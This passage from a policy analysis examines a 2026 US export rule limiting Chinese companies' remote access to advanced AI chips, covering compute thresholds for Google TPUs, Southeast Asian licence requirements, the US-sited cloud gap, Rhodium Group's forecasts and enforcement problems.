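Five racks of 64 Ironwood chips each fall just below the threshold, and adding six more chips exceeds it. A full pod of 9,216 chips has an aggregate TPP of about 340 million, 28 times the threshold.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5p | 7,344 | 1,634 |
| TPU v6e (Trillium) | 14,688 | 817 |
| TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 36,912 | 326 |
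| TPU 8t | About 50,400 | About 240 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |

The H100 figure agrees with an older comparison. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equated 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, which works out to about 760 GPUs for 12 million TPP.

This is a small amount of computing by frontier AI standards. At 34 per cent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 325 Ironwoods would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. Performing 10^26 operations in the same time would take about 50 times as many chips.

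A company could try to rent just under the limit in 50 different data centres. BIS partly anticipated this by counting "linked data centers" together, meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. Sites run by 50 independent operators might not count as linked, but the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, so most training methods would be very slow across that many sites. The threshold is therefore a fairly good barrier to large training runs. It does much less to stop a company from training small models or running models it already has.

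Counting linked data centres together is likely to affect Google more than a small operator. Google connects its data centres through its own network and moves work between them, so BIS could treat several of them as one. A site's Chinese customers also appear to count together. If so, three Chinese companies each renting 150 Ironwoods from linked Google sites would put Google over the threshold, although none would alone. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve such customers from the rest. They expect the threshold and the counting method to be important subjects for comments.

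### Three data centres in Singapore

The same rule introduced a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The requirement covers transfers within each country as well as imports, so a Malaysian company needs a licence to sell its chips to another Malaysian company.

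Chips going to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports on them. Stan describes the reports as monthly. The exemption applies only to this country requirement, so an American company still needs a licence to give Chinese customers more than 12 million TPP from a foreign data centre.

Google can therefore bring TPUs to its own site in Singapore without a licence, as long as the reports are filed. It would need a licence to rent a pod there to Tencent's Singapore subsidiary, because Tencent's headquarters are in China. It is less clear whether the rule covers the access to AI models that Google already sells to such subsidiaries. BIS included "indirect" access to computing power and mentioned running models as well as training them. The rule might therefore cover a Chinese group whose questions to Gemini kept more than 325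 Ironwoods busy, if those chips were outside the US.

If a Singaporean neocloud buys TPUs, however, its supplier needs a licence for every shipment. It is less clear whether a licence is needed if the neocloud only houses and maintains TPUs for an American company, as Fluidstack does for Anthropic in the United States. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users", so Anthropic could argue that it was the end user in such an arrangement and that the shipment was exempt. But the neocloud would have physical custody of the chips, which is what matters for smuggling. An exporter would be wise to ask BIS before relying on this argument.

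The law gives TPUs no advantage. A local neocloud faces the same requirement whether it buys Nvidia chips or TPUs, and Microsoft can bring GPUs to its own Singapore site as easily as Google can bring TPUs. But the requirement will cost Nvidia more, because it has built a large business with neoclouds in Southeast Asia. Google has announced no TPU sales to any of them, so it loses only possible future customers.

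### TPUs inside the United States

Most Google Cloud locations that offer TPUs are in the United States, so whether the rule covers Chinese customers who use those sites matters a great deal. The rule's wording is inconsistent. Its summary refers to "overseas data centers", while its background section refers to data centres "wherever located". The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), mentions "third countries".

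The licence requirement applies to exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which export law defines as changes of use or user within a foreign country. Google does none of these when it installs a Taiwanese-made TPU in Iowa or later rents that chip to a company in Beijing. Wiley Rein likewise concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing but not entirely reversed it.

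The rule therefore almost certainly doesn't cover Chinese customers who use TPUs located in the United States. The case is doubtful if a customer rents 200 Ironwoods in Singapore and 200 in Iowa, and Google's network links the two sites. BIS would have to decide whether the chips in Iowa count towards the total.

This gap could undermine the rule's purpose. A Chinese company that loses access to chips in Malaysia could ask Google for the same amount of computing in Iowa, and Google would not need an American export licence to provide it, though it might refuse for political reasons.

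Congress has considered a broader law, the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would let Commerce control remote access directly. It would cover a foreign person's use, over a network, of any item under US jurisdiction if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The user must be in a different location from the item, but the item can be anywhere, so Commerce could require a licence for a foreign person's remote use of TPUs in Iowa.

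The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where The Lobby also lists a Senate version. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* also lists the House bill as in committee. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

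The House debate, in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), also raises the question of whether existing law authorises the November rule. Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, said that physical export controls did not apply to remote access, and he wanted to give Commerce the power to regulate it. BIS issued the rule without waiting for that power. It can argue that it is controlling the supply of chips to data centres, which existing law allows. This argument is stronger for new shipments than for chips that are already installed and only change customers. A data-centre operator could challenge the rule's use on installed chips, and the bill would remove most of the doubt about BIS's authority.

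### Two forecasts of the American lead

In December 2026, Rhodium Group published two scenarios for American policy. They compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, at home or abroad.

In the first scenario, President Trump takes a transactional approach to China, and Chinese companies can rent American chips only through the American hyperscalers. In the second, the US strictly enforces rules against smuggling and remote access, and withdraws the H200 licences. The outcome for 2030 in both scenarios depends on how quickly China increases its own chip production.

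| US compute as a multiple of Chinese compute | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access through US hyperscalers | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12, up from 6 | 17 | 5 |

If the United States had the same amount of compute in both scenarios, Chinese companies would have about 3.4 times as much compute in 2030 under the first policy as under the second, assuming slow growth in Chinese chip production. With fast growth, the ratio would be about 1.7. American policy on renting therefore matters more if China struggles to make its own chips.

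The measure counts American compute by where the chips are and Chinese compute by who can use them, so a TPU in Iowa that Google rents to a Chinese company would count toward both totals. If many Chinese customers used chips inside the United States, the ratio would overstate the computing power left for American developers.

The argument over which policy is better is partly about timing. Rhodium Group connects it to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and others who favour strict controls think a lead of a few months could be decisive once models can build their successors without human help. They also argue that the United States can safely slow its own frontier development only if China slows down too. For them, the ratio in 2027 may matter more than the ratio in 2030. People who expect gradual progress have less reason to give up Chinese revenue for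 a temporary lead.

Rhodium Group thinks the most likely result is a confused policy between the two, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree with each other. It also thinks neither policy can work unless smuggling and unregulated renting end. If a Chinese company can rent the same chips from an unsupervised neocloud, it has little reason to accept conditions from Google.

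### Google as a supervised gateway

In Rhodium Group's first scenario, the hyperscalers would act as gateways. Chinese companies could use American chips, but an American company would hold the hardware, check the customers and be able to cut them off. The November rule already provides much of the legal basis for this. American clouds can expand in Southeast Asia without country licences, and BIS can approve their larger Chinese customers one by one.

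BIS also treats renting more leniently than owning. By default, it refuses a licence for chips going to a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia, but if the same company wants to rent chips from Google there, BIS will consider the case on its merits.

Google would be well placed for the role, since its billing records show how many chips each customer uses and for how long. A licence should limit total chip-hours as well as the number of chips. If BIS let Google rent one Ironwood pod to a Chinese developer with no limit on hours, the developer could complete two training runs of 10^26 operations in a year, at the speed assumed above, without exceeding the licensed number of chips. BIS could also require the customer to declare large training runs in advance, and have an outside auditor compare the declarations with Google's billing records.

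The auditor would be important because Google would profit from every customer it approved. Google has defended selling AI services to subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which suggests that it would follow the government's limits and not add much stricter ones of its own.

Two members of Congress proposed a more modest change in June 2026. Their Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Josh Gottheimer, one of the two, said this would give companies the legal clarity to do so. The bill would help companies that already suspect misuse but worry about breaching a customer's privacy, though it would not affect companies that choose not to look for misuse.

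Microsoft and Amazon could also provide remote access to Nvidia's chips, which Chinese engineers would find easier to use than TPUs. TPUs would give the United States some extra influence, because a developer that had adapted its software to them would have few other places to run it if Google cut off access. But these developers would also learn how to program TPUs, which would slowly create a market in China for smuggled ones.

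Chip supply also limits the idea. Google does not have enough TPUs for its own models and existing customers, so renting pods to Chinese companies would leave fewer for both. The January 2026 rule addresses a similar problem for H200s by forbidding sales to China that delay American orders. BIS could put a comparable condition in a cloud licence, but compliance would be harder to check because cloud companies constantly reassign their chips.

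### Who benefits from the exemption

The exemption for American companies will strengthen the largest clouds in Southeast Asia and Brazil. Google can open a new site and file reports, while a local competitor has to wait for BIS to decide on its licence. A customer that needs chips soon will probably choose Google. Governments that want their own AI industries may see the exemption as trade policy presented as security policy, especially since BIS also threatens import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

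None of the known smuggling cases compiled by Epoch AI involves chips from hyperscalers' data centres, which supports some preference for hyperscalers. But the exemption depends on where a company is headquartered, not on how well it looks after its chips. A small American company could also qualify, even though prosecutors have accused the owner of one in California of smuggling servers to China.

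An exemption based on custody would fit the risk better. BIS could offer it to any operator, whatever its nationality, that accepted inspections, kept an inventory of its chips and identified its customers. A well-run Singaporean neocloud could then compete with Google on equal terms. However, BIS would have to inspect more sites than it does under the present exemption.

### Whether Commerce can enforce it

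The Commerce Department, which is responsible for the rule, may not have wanted it. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) unusually announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, who told the *Wall Street Journal* that this showed Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end". This is his inference, but it fits the Treasury Secretary's complaint that Commerce had blocked action for months, including in the Megaspeed affair.

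Even a willing department would find the rule hard to enforce. At about 1.2 kilowatts each, 325 Ironwoods draw about 390 kilowatts, a small part of a large data centre's load, so satellite images and electricity bills wouldn't reveal a Chinese customer of that size. BIS would have to rely on the operator's records, an informant or an inspection with the host country's consent. The rule also covers customers who hide behind a reseller or a front company, but BIS would still have to find them.

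The main penalty for a foreign operator is losing access to future chips, which is a serious threat to a neocloud that wants to grow but a weak one to an operator that already has all the chips it expects to need. The US could also fine or prosecute an operator, but this is difficult if the company has no staff or property in the United States.

Enforcement should be easier for TPUs than for Nvidia's chips, at least for now. BIS can ask Google, Oracle and Crux which of their customers have Chinese parent companies and how many chip-hours those customers used, and all three have a lot to lose by lying. For Nvidia's chips, it would have to ask the same of many small operators in several countries. TPUs will lose some of this advantage if Google starts selling them to neoclouds abroad.

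### Whether controls push China towards its own chips

Jensen Huang and others argue that refusing to rent chips to Chinese companies will make those companies buy Chinese chips sooner. Huawei and its competitors would gain customers, and the United States would lose the influence that comes from supplying a rival. A Chinese developer that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips may not switch back, even if Washington later relaxes the rules.

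Rhodium Group's figures allow a rough test of this argument. Suppose strict enforcement caused Chinese production to grow quickly, while access through American clouds would have kept it slow. The American lead in 2030 would be fivefold in both cases, though strict enforcement would still have given the larger lead in 2027. On these numbers, the push towards Chinese chips could cancel the benefit of strict controls by 2030 but would not make them worse than the alternative. The comparison leaves out the years after 2030, the lost revenue and the value of China's dependence, the parts of the argument Huang stresses most.

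It is also uncertain how much an open gateway would slow China's own chip production. The Chinese government already wants its companies to do without American chips, and those companies have good reason to fear depending on a service that the US government can switch off. Conditions such as close monitoring and the power to disconnect a customer make a gateway safer for the United States but less attractive to Chinese companies.

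The November rule also restricts the Chinese alternative. It removes some of the ways chip designers in China, and in other countries that need a licence, could persuade a foreign factory that their product was not a controlled AI chip. Chinese designers will therefore rely more on factories in China, so the rule's effect on the American lead will depend largely on how fast those factories can grow.
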